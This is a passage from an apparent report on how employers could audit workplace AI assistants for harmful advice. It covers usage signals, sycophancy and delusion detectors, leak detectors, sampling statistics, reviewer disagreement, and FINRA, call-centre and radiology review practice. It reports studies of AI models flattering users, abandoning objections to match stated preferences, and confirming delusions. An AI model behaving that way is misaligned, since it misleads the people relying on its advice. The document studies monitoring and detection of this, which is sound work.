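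Work chats can also move between these rows. Anthropic's researchers noticed that a conversation about a difficult work situation might combine advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and a discussion of burnout. A filter that gave each chat only one label could classify all of this as "career" and miss the part that mattered.

An employer's overall rate could depend heavily on what its chats are about. Suppose 8% of chats about people and 0.5% of all others show moderate or severe potential. In an engineering firm where 2% of 10,000 chats are about people, 16 of those and 49 of the others would show it, for a total of 65. In a personnel department where 40% of 10,000 chats are about people, the total would be 350. The engineering firm should still not ignore its chats about people, because they would account for about a quarter of its 65 cases.

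Some differences would probably lower the rates at work. For example, employees who know their employer can read the chats may confide less. Other differences could raise the rates, such as pressure to use the tool or a belief that the company has checked it. The rates also describe the Claude models of December 2025, and Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other providers' models.

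The rating scale would need changes before an employer could use it. Handing over many decisions counts as a warning sign in someone's private life, but a workplace assistant is largely meant to take over drafts and routine choices. A manager who has Copilot write every difficult email might get a worrying score for action distortion when he is only saving time. It would be more worrying if he also let it decide whom to dismiss.

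The second warehouse shows the opposite problem. The instructions count financial decisions worth more than $10,000 as high-stakes, so a chat that endorsed the manager's forecast without question could rate as moderate or worse. But if he spread the work over several chats, a classifier that rated each chat separately might find nothing wrong.

Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so that others can compare assistants. An employer with access to its own chat logs could adapt the instructions by adding wrong calculations and unsafe instructions, dropping the penalty for routine delegation, and linking chats about the same project. It would have to check the new version against ratings by people who know the work, because the published agreement rates apply only to the original.

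## How well usage signals and automatic detectors work

Using a language model to rate every chat means letting software read everything staff type. An employer might prefer signals that need less of the text, such as telemetry, which needs none. But ordinary work often leaves the same traces in telemetry as a harmful chat.

### Long chats, late nights and thumbs down

| Signal | What it could indicate | Innocent use that looks the same |
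|---|---|---|
| Long chats | A belief that grows with each reply | Debugging a program or editing a long report |
| Frequent or growing use | Reliance on the assistant for decisions | An employee who has learned to use the tool well |
| Chats late at night | Distress or obsession | Shift work or a deadline |
| A thumbs down | Bad advice | A slow or badly formatted answer |
| Repeated returns to one topic | A fixed idea | A project that lasts for weeks |

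Length is the most obvious signal, since Claude chats that distorted reality tended to get worse as they went on. But even the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study of chatbot harm mostly had short conversations. The median was 14 messages and the average about 82, so a few very long conversations contained many of the messages. An alarm set at 50 messages would have missed most of these people's conversations, though it might have caught the worst ones.

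Total usage time has been easier to link to harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. But the researchers didn't assign people to use it more or less, so some may have used it heavily because they had lost company.

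*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. Frequency of use distinguished those who felt dependent on AI from the rest, but session length did not. Those who felt dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Both use and dependence were self-reported. Employers hope staff will use the tools they pay for about several times a day, so frequent use at work may not indicate dependence.

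Neither study examined the quality of the advice. If a payroll clerk asks one question, gets the wrong filing date and closes the window, the record of that session looks normal.

The length of the model's reasoning before it answers is no more useful. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found only a weak correlation between reasoning length and whether the model gave in to the user. Longer reasoning went with more sycophancy in some models and less in others.

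*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chats of 766 people with their answers to a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their chats between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. The researchers note that insomnia, shift work or caring for a relative could explain a late chat. About a quarter of the participants had at least moderate symptoms, so if everyone chatted equally often, two-thirds of the night-time chats would come from people without them.

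The time of day when someone uses a chatbot is also evidence about the user rather than the answers. In a set of mostly health-related chats, ChatGPT's average sycophancy score was nearly the same for people with more symptoms (3.86 out of 5) as for the others (3.83).

A thumbs down is feedback on the answer itself, but it works best when the user can see that the answer is unhelpful. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that some participants who imagined receiving a potentially harmful answer skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it. Marta wouldn't look for another way to report her answer, because she liked it. Claude users likewise tended to like the chats that had worse ratings.

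Software has to read and label people's chats to notice that someone keeps returning to one topic, even if no person reads them. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their chats. Each message in such a history may look ordinary even when the pattern is clear. The manager's chats about a second warehouse would also form a pattern, but so would those of a colleague planning one sensibly.

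Analysing users' words added little. Sehgal and colleagues' best classifier for depression flagged 49% of the people with symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had them. Among people picked at random, 25% would have had symptoms. The researchers consider the classifier too weak for screening, and it wasn't built to detect bad advice.

### Detecting sycophancy from the answer alone

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues tried to detect sycophancy itself by counting how often a model changed sides to match the user's stated preference. They collected 290,460 answers from 17 models on 600 everyday topics.

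The models' reversal rates ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B. Workplace topics had one of the highest rates, at about 32%, while health had 13%. The 32% covers all 17 models, including nine openly downloadable ones, most of which reversed far more often than the eight commercial models. No commercial model exceeded 17.5% across all topics, so the workplace rate for a typical office assistant is probably lower than 32%.

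The researchers suspect that models maintain their objections when widely shared norms are at stake but drop them on matters that sound like personal choices. Some of these reversals may be harmless, such as when an assistant drops its objection to an employee's preference for answering email first thing in the morning.

Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors to recognise the reversals and measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen sycophantic answer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

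The table compares the trained detector that did best on average with two "zero-shot" judges, language models that received instructions but no training for the task.

| Detector | Mistral answers | GPT answers | Gemini answers | Average of five model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 88.1% | 64.9% | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Zero-shot judge, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.0% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 59.0% |
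| Zero-shot judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 59.1% | 56.6% | 53.6% |

Much of the trained detector's lead came from Mistral's models, which flattered often and perhaps more formulaically. On GPT and Gemini, which offices are more likely to use, it did about as well as the better zero-shot judge. Every detector performed close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models.

Detectors also did worse on models that were missing from their training data. In a test with a smaller classifier, AUROC averaged 66.7% on the model family in its training data and 59.5% on other families. This matters in practice because an employer's assistant may switch to a new model at any time.

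Training on all nine open models at once raised AUROC on the GPT models to about 79%. Detectors trained only on GPT answers scored well below that, probably because their smaller training set was less varied. The 70.1% is therefore unlikely to be the best such detectors can do.

The test was also harder than an employer's task. The detector saw only the answer, without the question or the model's neutral opinion, and the same praise for a plan can be flattery from one model and an honest opinion from another. The researchers had also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed obvious clues. The zero-shot judges were small models, much weaker than the best available in 2026. An employer could give a stronger model the whole chat.

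Some evidence suggests this would help. Conlon and Schwardmann had Claude Sonnet 4 read every transcript from their experiment on AI and decisions and rate the AI's agreement and flattery on nine-point scales. Where the ratings were higher, the AI did less to bring together users who had leaned in opposite directions. The ratings were therefore related to what people later decided, which Jiang and colleagues didn't measure. But bringing people together is an effect on a group, so the result doesn't show that the ratings can identify a single harmful chat.

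### Why warmth is a poor warning sign

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against searching for warm, validating language to detect flattery, even though flattery often sounds kind. The study simulated 4,200 conversations in which a language model played a user whose distress grew until they spoke of self-harm or of harming others. The 30 invented users were based on 40 real cases. Each user appeared in two versions, one with a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient, and one with the same distress but no delusion.

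Of the six models that played the chatbot, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, while the four open models did so in 41 to 61%. GPT-5.5 was also less dismissive of users' feelings than Claude, so a more sympathetic model can be just as safe.

When the open models validated a deluded user's emotions, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm 73 to 81% of the time. For matched users without a delusion, the figure was 28 to 38%. A search for warmth would have flagged both sets of conversations, and a search for distress would have done no better because the models recognised it about equally often in both.

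A chatbot's acceptance of the user's premises was a better warning sign. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of accepted premises were correlated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (−0.44), while in conversations without one they were correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Accepting a true premise does no harm. If someone says he has lost his job, a chatbot that believes him can go on to suggest where to get support.

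"The pattern looks deliberate" accepts Marta's premise, whereas "That must have been upsetting" would have been a kind and harmless reply. In the warehouse chats, every improvement to the manager's memo assumes that demand will double, and a reviewer would notice this only by reading the chats together.

Recognising a false premise is itself difficult. Aquilina and colleagues had the four open models judge, before replying, whether the user was deluded. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns without a delusion, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of turns with one. Qwen3 30B did much better, but delusions such as the belief that the chatbot is a god are easier to recognise as false than an optimistic sales forecast.

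### How closely AI judges agree with experts

Larger models, or models with better instructions, can come quite close to human judgement. Researchers have tested this most in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies of AI judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

*Judge AI* (2026) reports that AI grades for law school exams correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes how Diekmann and colleagues had five open models judge answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety. Aquilina and colleagues checked their AI judges against people, as did Moore and colleagues. Both groups report agreement on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

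| Field | What the AI judged | Agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Exam answers | Correlation of up to 0.93 | Not given |
| Medicine | Safety of answers to medical questions | Same verdict in 68 to 99% of cases | Not given |
| Mental health, safety | Whether a chatbot confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or suggested help | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
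| Mental health, empathy | How a chatbot responded to feelings | 0.31 to 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Logs of harmed users | 28 behaviours of users and chatbots | 0.57 | 0.61 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A correlation measures whether the AI ranks answers in the same order as the professor. An AI that graded every student one grade too high could still have a correlation of 1.0, but it would pass students who should fail. Percentage agreement can also make an AI judge look better than it is. If 99 of 100 answers are safe, a program that labels every answer safe agrees with the expert 99% of the time but misses the only dangerous answer.

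The mental health figures suggest that AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is encouraging for questions such as whether a chatbot suggested help, but less useful for empathy, because the human raters often disagreed about it and an employer would have no firm standard to check the AI against.

Exams are also easier to grade than advice, because the professor wrote the question and knows what a good answer contains. *Judge AI* notes that many legal studies compared AI with students or research assistants, who may not represent experienced professionals well. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* calls it an open question whether AI can match skilled clinicians in judging if a free-form answer is complete.

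None of this covers a decision such as whether to build a warehouse. An AI judge could detect that the assistant never asked for the sales figures, but it couldn't determine whether the plan was bad without them.

Employers can improve their chances of catching bad advice by writing down what a good answer looks like. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites research in which marking instructions written for each question worked better than general ones. For payroll advice, those instructions could include the correct filing date. This is practical when the employer knows the questions in advance, which is a good reason to test the AI with its own questions.

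### Putting invented cases to the assistant

Testing an assistant on invented cases, known as active testing, spares staff from having their chats read. The tester also decides the facts of each case, so nobody has to find out what Marta's colleagues were thinking.

Marta's case could have two versions. In the first, the user reports one meeting and one silence, as Marta did. In the second, the user also pastes an email in which the colleagues discuss taking over her client. A good assistant would suggest innocent explanations in the first and take the suspicion seriously in the second. The warehouse case could also have two versions, one with flat sales and one with doubled sales.

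The second version matters because an assistant that contradicted everyone would pass a test made up only of mistaken users. *FIGS* (2026), a set of 500 scripted conversations, includes both sycophancy and validation that the user deserves. One of its sycophancy themes, a user who seeks backing after being treated badly by others, is close to Marta's situation. The stakes range from hobbies to work output, a colleague's good opinion or the loss of a job.

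Unlike a real user, a fixed script doesn't adapt to what the assistant says. *SPINE* (2026) uses software to write each new challenge in response to the assistant's last reply, for up to 25 turns. This might show whether an assistant that initially objects to the warehouse still objects after the manager has argued with it for an hour.

An employer could also copy Jiang and colleagues' method, which used 50 topics in each area of life. Asking each of 50 workplace questions 30 times neutrally and 30 times with a slant would produce 3,000 answers, and software could count the reversals.

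Such tests measure how an assistant responds to a situation, but not how often staff get into it. If an assistant fails half the cases about quarrels, the damage depends on how often staff ask about them. Simulated users are also tidier than real ones, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. The employer would need to test the assistant as staff use it, with the same instructions and access to company files, and repeat the tests when the provider changes the model.

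### Leak detectors also make mistakes

Researchers have measured the error rates of leak detectors more precisely. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) tested a detector they built at Cisco against three others. They set each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations for each type of data, then measured how much personal data it still found in two test collections.

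The Cisco detector found 97.6% of the card numbers in one collection and 99.7% in the other. Two other detectors found only 57% and 69% in the first collection but over 97% in the second. The Cisco detector also found all the English examples in a group of identifiers that included card and tax numbers, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

Even here, the results depend on who defines a leak. Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel both collections according to their own definitions. Their detector's result for Social Security numbers was 92% under the new labels but 24% under one collection's original labels, with the same text. The original labels counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, but Hsu and Berlin didn't because the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

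Commercial tools vary too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 documents. Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, found 97% of the Social Security numbers, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. None could tell a home address from an employer's. A tool like this might detect Marta's list, but it might also stop a colleague from pasting the company's own office address.

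The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the text. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about a quarter of the items Presidio flagged were personal data, because it flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio found email addresses perfectly, but only 13% of the dates and times it flagged were personal data.

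Pattern-based tools do worst when sensitive information has no regular format. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio detected 7% of the most sensitive personal details in its test, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Language models may therefore be the better choice for detecting company secrets. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) gave a model a 106-line policy in plain English and had it check prompts before they reached a coding assistant. The model stopped 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped and 3% of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, it stopped only 60% of the prompts it should have stopped. That gap suggests the zero-shot judges of sycophancy might also improve with better instructions.

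But the prompts were artificial, and the confidential ones included text marked as restricted. The engineer who describes a coating process in his own words gives the software no such clue. Results also depended on the model. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 64% of the sensitive prompts and 15% of the harmless ones.

Comparing these tools with sycophancy detectors requires knowing the share of cases each finds at a given false positive rate. Jiang and colleagues instead report AUROC, which can be roughly converted. If the scores for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers form bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 70.1% would find about 13% of the sycophantic answers at a false positive rate of 3%, and about 1% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

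| Detector | What it looks for | Share found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin | Card numbers | 97.6 to 99.7% | At most 0.1% |
| Park and colleagues | Sensitive or manipulative prompts | 96.5% | 3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, best average | Sycophantic reversals | About 13% (estimate) | 3% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Depressive symptoms | 49% | About 32% |

The gap is very large, and it matters more because even a good detector produces many false alarms when the harm is rare. But the comparison favours leak detectors because the table uses card numbers, which are among the easiest sensitive data to find. Results for paraphrased trade secrets would probably be much closer to the sycophancy row. A strong model that read whole chats might also do much better than Jiang and colleagues' detector, which was given only the answer.

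A detector's mistakes are also easier to handle when the problem is a leak. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company whose software can replace a sensitive value with a realistic substitute, send the prompt to the AI, and put the real value back into the reply. If the software mistakes an order number for a card number, the employee may never notice. Replacing bad advice in a similar way would require knowing what the good advice was.

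## How many chats an audit must read

When a harm is rare, an auditor reading chats at random may never find a case. In a hypothetical firm, staff have 50,000 chats a week with the company's assistant, and 0.076% of them, or 38, contain seriously harmful advice. The assumed rate is borrowed from Sharma and colleagues' figure for severe reality distortion potential in consumer chats with Claude.

### Reading chats at random

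Suppose the firm picks 500 chats at random each week and a reviewer reads them all. If a share *p* of chats is harmful, the chance that any one chat is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* chats in a sample are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one harmful chat is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.00076 and *n* at 500, the chance of finding at least one is about 32%. The reviewer finds nothing in about two weeks out of three, after reading for about 42 hours if each chat takes five minutes. For a 95% chance of finding one, the firm would have to read about 3,940 chats a week, which is full-time work for eight people. On average they would find three of the 38.

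If a sample of *n* chats contains no harmful ones, the firm can still estimate the highest plausible rate of harmful chats. The rule of three puts it at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harmful chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* times *p* reaches 3, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. Finding none in 500 means the rate is probably below 0.6%. But 0.6% of 50,000 weekly chats is 300, so a manager who concluded from the sample that there was no problem could be badly wrong.

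The firm also has to decide whether to sample chats or people. Suppose it has 5,000 employees with ten chats each, and all 38 harmful chats belong to four of them. Reading every chat by 50 randomly chosen employees still means reading 500 chats, but the chance of including any of the four is only about 4%. But reading one person's chats together is the only way to notice something like the manager's slow campaign for a second warehouse.

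### Reading what a classifier flags

Suppose the firm now has a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, which is probably better than a program that looks for bad advice would achieve.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Harmless | 500 | 49,462 | 49,962 |
| Total | 534 | 49,466 | 50,000 |

Only 34 of the 534 flagged chats are harmful, a precision of about 6%, so the reviewer reads about fifteen harmless chats for every harmful one. A random sample of 534 chats would contain 0.4 harmful ones on average, so the reviewer finds about 84 times as many in the same week by reading flagged chats instead.

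Precision is low mainly because there are so many harmless chats, so lowering the false positive rate would raise it more than improving sensitivity would. If the classifier caught all 38 harmful chats, its precision would rise only from 6% to 7%. If it caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless chats, it would flag 84 chats in total and its precision would be 41%.

A weak detector gives a much worse result. The best trained sycophancy detector in Jiang and colleagues' study would find roughly 13% of cases at a false positive rate of 3%. In this firm, a detector like that would flag about 1,500 chats a week, five of them harmful, so reviewers would read three times as many chats and find a seventh as many harmful ones.

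### Checking the chats that nobody flagged

Reading flagged chats can't reveal what the classifier missed. The firm could also read a random sample of 500 unflagged chats, but there is only about a 4% chance that it would include any of the four missed cases. If it includes none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 297 missed chats, so the classifier's true sensitivity could be as low as about 10%.

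If the reviewer happened to find one harmful chat among the 500 sampled, the firm would overestimate the total. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI output, sets out the standard way to combine samples from different groups, which is to weight each group's result by its share of the whole. Each sampled chat stands for about 99 unflagged ones, so the firm would estimate 99 missed cases and a total of 133, when the true total is 38. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four missed chats, it would have to read more than half of all unflagged chats.

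The sample is still worth taking because it can expose a large blind spot. Suppose the classifier looks for flattery, but the assistant also gives the wrong payroll date in 1,000 chats a week. A random sample of 500 unflagged chats from one week would contain about ten of these errors. Weekly samples also add up. In a year the firm would read 26,000 unflagged chats and find about two of the roughly 200 that the classifier had missed, provided that neither the classifier nor the assistant had changed.

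*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a two-part design of this kind to count pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports. A classifier flags a fraction of a percent of the reports, and people check its answers about those. They also read a large random sample of the rest, checking only whether each report mentions a pregnancy. The researchers then add the results of the two parts.

*AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian leanings in language models, estimates the true rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of items flagged, then dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For the invented firm, that is (1.0676% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which correctly gives 0.076%.

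But the firm would have to know its false positive rate almost exactly. If the rate were really 0.9% and the firm assumed 1%, the formula would give minus 18 harmful chats a week. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the firm would have to check about 38,000 harmless chats. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids this problem by correcting for classifier error only among the flagged reports.

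Correction works better for common categories. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), people reviewed some of a model's labels on 2,977 British police incident logs. The resulting correction cut the share of logs in the "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%, because the model had applied that label too often. The estimates for the rarer kinds of vulnerability remained imprecise.

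### A fault in one chat in fifty

Random audits are much more useful for milder, more common faults. For example, in 2% of chats the assistant might quote a leave policy that the company has since replaced.

| | Prevalence 0.076% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chats a week | 38 | 1,000 |
| Average number in 500 random chats | 0.4 | 10 |
| Chance that 500 random chats include one | 32% | Over 99.9% |
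| Chats needed for a 95% chance of one | About 3,940 | 149 |
| Chats the classifier flags | 534 | 1,390 |
| Precision of the flags | 6% | 65% |

If the reviewer finds ten faulty chats in 500, the firm can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 1% and 3.6%. The firm can learn that it has a problem without a classifier, and the ten chats will probably show what the problem is.

Smaller samples can be enough for more common faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 200 transcripts for estimating how often something goes wrong in tests of AI agents, which gives a margin of error below five percentage points when the rate is 10% or less. The number also depends on how many violations the grader catches. In one of the paper's calculations, a grader that catches 95% of them needs 147 transcripts, while one that catches half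 needs 292 for the same precision.

Measuring improvement takes more reading than finding the fault. If the firm updates its documents and the rate falls from 2% to 1%, a sample of 500 will contain about five faulty chats instead of ten, and that drop could easily be luck. The firm would need to read about 2,300 chats from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

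### When reviewers disagree

All of this assumes that the reviewer is always right. But people raise false alarms just as software does, and when harmful chats are rare, those errors can inflate the estimated rate. A random sample of 500 chats contains 0.4 harmful ones on average. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats would flag about five of them, and the firm would estimate a rate of about 1.1%, roughly fourteen times the true rate.

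Experts can disagree widely even about work in their own field. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialist radiologists scored possible errors in colleagues' reports. Their agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to two categories.

Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Suppose two reviewers each call ten of 100 chats harmful but pick only five of the same ones. They agree on 90 chats, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. The radiologists' kappa was considerably lower.

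Better instructions should help. A reviewer who must decide whether the warehouse memo was "harmful" has little to go on, but a written rubric can break the question into parts:

- Did the assistant ask for facts that could change the answer, such as the sales figures?
- Did it separate what the manager had shown from what he had assumed?
- Did it mention the main way the plan could fail?
- How much would a person who relied on the answer stand to lose?

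Each question needs examples of a good and a bad answer, written by someone who knows the work. A payroll specialist should grade payroll advice, but probably not warehouse advice.

Reviewers should also not know how things turned out. Knowing that demand failed to double will make the memo's flaws look obvious, while knowing that it did double may make them look like boldness. The file should therefore end with the assistant's answer.

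For a similar reason, the firm should mix flagged and unflagged chats and hide which are which, since a reviewer who sees a flag may look for a reason to agree with it. The reviewer in *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checked 1,000 of 19,405 research publications without seeing the AI's labels or its reasons for them. Based on this check, the researchers multiplied one of the AI's main counts by about 0.42, a deliberately conservative correction.

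Double marking means that two readers grade each chat separately and a third settles any dispute. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only one harmless chat in 10,000. Real mistakes overlap more than that, because both readers can misjudge the same ambiguous chat. Requiring both to agree also misses more harmful chats. If each independently catches 90% of them, both catch only 81%, so a third reader is needed to settle the disagreements.

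The weekly audit would now cover 534 flagged chats and 500 unflagged ones. Marking each of them twice would take about 172 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time reviewers, and would expose every chat to a second reader. It would take less time to double-mark only the chats that the first reader calls harmful and a random tenth of the rest.

### How brokerage firms review messages

Brokerage firms have reviewed samples of staff messages for decades. Their regulator, FINRA, once required them to review all correspondence about securities transactions, but relaxed the rule in 1998 because email had made it impractical. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) lets firms search for suspicious words, read a random sample, or do both. It recommends considering a random sample when a firm doubts its word list, and the same doubt is the reason to read unflagged chats.

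FINRA sets no minimum percentage of messages to review and asks only that the amount be reasonable. A firm can read more messages from a branch with riskier business or an employee with a disciplinary record. Under Rule 3110, the record of each review has to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. FINRA says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

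A firm may learn what counts as a reasonable email review only when FINRA fines it. BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019) describes FINRA's settlement with Wilson-Davis, a firm with about 36 brokers. Its president alternated each week between reading 100 random emails and reading those that contained one of 24 search terms. FINRA found both methods inadequate and fined the firm $32,500. Bill Singer, who writes the blog, objected that FINRA never said how many emails would have been enough. His criticism is fair, but 100 emails is a small sample. Even if the president found nothing wrong in them, he could only conclude that the rate of bad emails was below about 3%.

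Vigilant's *Failure of Properly Implementing WSPs* (2024) reports that another firm was fined $45,000 after reviewing 0.26% of its emails over about four years. One of its search terms was its own name, which appeared in almost every email. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Inadequate Supervision over Electronic Communications*, apparently about the same case, reports that the firm chose emails roughly at random. FINRA also criticised the firm for not naming reviewers, so the fine doesn't establish that 0.26% is always too little. At the invented firm, reviewing 0.26% would mean reading 130 chats a week, with a 9% chance that they include a seriously harmful one.

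Larger firms have struggled with too many flagged messages. Smarsh, which sells message archiving, describes a broker-dealer whose system flagged about 19% of its 90,000 to 100,000 daily emails. A team of hundreds worked weekends and was still months behind. FINRA fined Raymond James $2 million partly because it had too few people to review flagged emails.

Reviewers who can't keep up may stop reading properly. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes a firm whose system flagged suspicious trades rather than messages. It produced nearly 150,000 alerts, and staff closed 98% of them without any investigation. Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags when there are few of them. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a system that correctly flagged 130 misleading emails to customers,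 all of which supervisors marked as compliant.

These settlements are a poor guide to how much misconduct reviews prevent, because FINRA has no reason to publish a case about a review that worked. But they suggest that an employer should hire enough reviewers for the number of flagged chats, and occasionally test them with a chat it already knows is bad.

### Do the brokerage rules cover AI chats?

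Regulators have not settled whether a broker's chat with an AI assistant counts as a message. FINRA's supervision rules cover the use of AI in general, and its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) adds that a firm using AI to review its correspondence should have policies on the AI's accuracy. But Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) explains that, as of July 2026, neither FINRA nor the SEC had said whether firms must keep prompts or their answers as records.

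The dispute is about whether a prompt is more like a note to a colleague, which firms have had to keep, or a web search, which they haven't. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives arguments for treating prompts as communications. A prompt to a public AI system goes to another company, whose staff may read it, and FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell the public.

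Some firms may start auditing chats before they know how many they need to read. Almazora (2026), in *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants*, describes a product that collects employees' Claude chats for supervisors to review. A firm could presumably draw a random sample from the archived chats, as it does from email.

In July 2026, FINRA also proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve retail communications, the material firms send to the public, before use and to let firms supervise them according to risk (Mayer Brown, 2026). If the change goes through, firms may do more of their checking after a message has gone out, as they would in an audit of AI chats.

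### Call centres and radiologists

Call centres check quality by listening to a few of each worker's calls. Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed* puts the usual number at four to eight a month. Clarity estimates that 1 to 3% of calls are reviewed, while LeadAdvisors' *AI-Assisted Call QA* (2026) puts the share at 8 to 12%. Both companies promote automated review, so they have an interest in making manual review look inadequate.

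Six calls a month is too few to judge one worker. If 2% of a worker's calls contain a serious mistake, a supervisor will hear such a call in about one month out of nine. destinationCRM's *Too Much Too Little Too Late* similarly notes that reviewing 2% of calls misses most of the rare but costly ones. There is little evidence that the checks improve service. Clarity reports that only 17% of call-centre workers think monitoring helps customer satisfaction, but this is an opinion, and workers may dislike monitoring for other reasons.

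Radiology has better data. In RADPEER, the common American system, a radiologist who reads a new scan also grades a colleague's report on the patient's earlier scan. Diagnostic Imaging describes one practice that tries to sample 1 to 2% of its scans and another where each radiologist reviews about 5% of their workload.

*Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 66 radiologists at a large private practice. They reviewed 29,044 randomly selected cases and disagreed with the original report in 0.69% of them. They considered the disagreement clinically significant in 0.42% of all cases. That is about 122 cases, an average of fewer than two per radiologist, so the practice could estimate its overall rate but hardly rank its doctors.

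The overall rate may also be too low. A radiologist quoted by Diagnostic Imaging puts significant misses at 1 to 4%, and Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* cites a range of 3 to 37% for discrepancies of all kinds. Definitions differ, but colleagues may also go easy on each other, which outside reviewers could help remedy. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, Merritt and Baram-Clothier (2013) had panels of academic radiologists review 200 to 300 random cases for each of 42 doctors. Even with samples that large, a doctor with no errors in 250 cases could have a true error rate as high as 1.2%.

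Peer review seems to have done little to make radiologists more accurate. PSQH's *Radiology* refers to a "lack of substantive improvement in diagnostic accuracy", and Radiology Business quotes researchers who were similarly disappointed. They recommend choosing cases for what doctors can learn from them instead of at random. Serious mistakes often come to light in other ways, such as surgery or a complaint.

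Everyone in a company may be using the same AI assistant, so an employer that finds a mistake in an audit can correct it for all of them at once. If ten chats in a sample quote the old leave policy, replacing the document corrects the answer for all 5,000 employees. A radiology practice doesn't have this advantage, because each radiologist makes different mistakes and has to learn from them separately.

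## What monitoring advice would cost in privacy

An employer that finds a fault in its AI assistant can fix it for everyone, but somebody usually has to read real chats to find faults in them. A reviewer who read Marta's chat would learn what she suspects two colleagues of doing behind her back.

### What a reviewer has to read

Software can find the phone numbers in Marta's chat without understanding anything about her, and the alert can leave out the rest of the conversation. But a reviewer judging the assistant's advice has to know what she believed, what evidence she had and how the assistant responded. In another employee's chat, the reviewer might have to read about a diagnosis, a divorce or a plan to resign.

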